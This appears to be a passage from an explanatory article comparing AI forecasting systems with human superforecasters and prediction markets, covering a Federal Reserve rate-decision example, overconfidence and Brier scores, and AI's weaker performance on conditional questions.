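Good Judgment's best example of human skill is the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, when the Fed cut interest rates. The Financial Times had compared forecasts from an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Fed's rate decisions since November 2024. Before the meeting, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was at first below 90%. Overall, the AI only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based indicators.

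If the superforecasters can do this regularly, they have information that would improve the AI's forecasts. But the test covers little more than a dozen meetings, and Good Judgment chose which one to describe. Someone with no special knowledge who rounds a correct 92% up to 100% will beat the market 92% of the time, though their average Brier score will be slightly worse (0.080 against 0.074) because of the few misses. A handful of successes is therefore not enough to show whether a forecaster has insight or is overconfident.

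Some human advantages are likely to be short-lived. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can, especially those that rely on JavaScript. A person who reads such a page can improve the AI's forecast today, but a better browsing tool would do the same. De Neufville expects other flaws, such as overconfidence and missed connections, to be harder to fix, but says human forecasters have them too. An AI system can also do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week.

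Combining human and machine forecasts can't remove an error that both make. Alexander's example is AI progress, which top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Any weighted average of two forecasts near 5% is also near 5%, so correcting it would take someone with a different view.

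Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, look more promising for people. For example, one might ask how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision makers often care more about these than about ordinary questions because they want to know what would follow from a choice. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but would improve gradually. They were working on a benchmark that should measure the gap within a few months.
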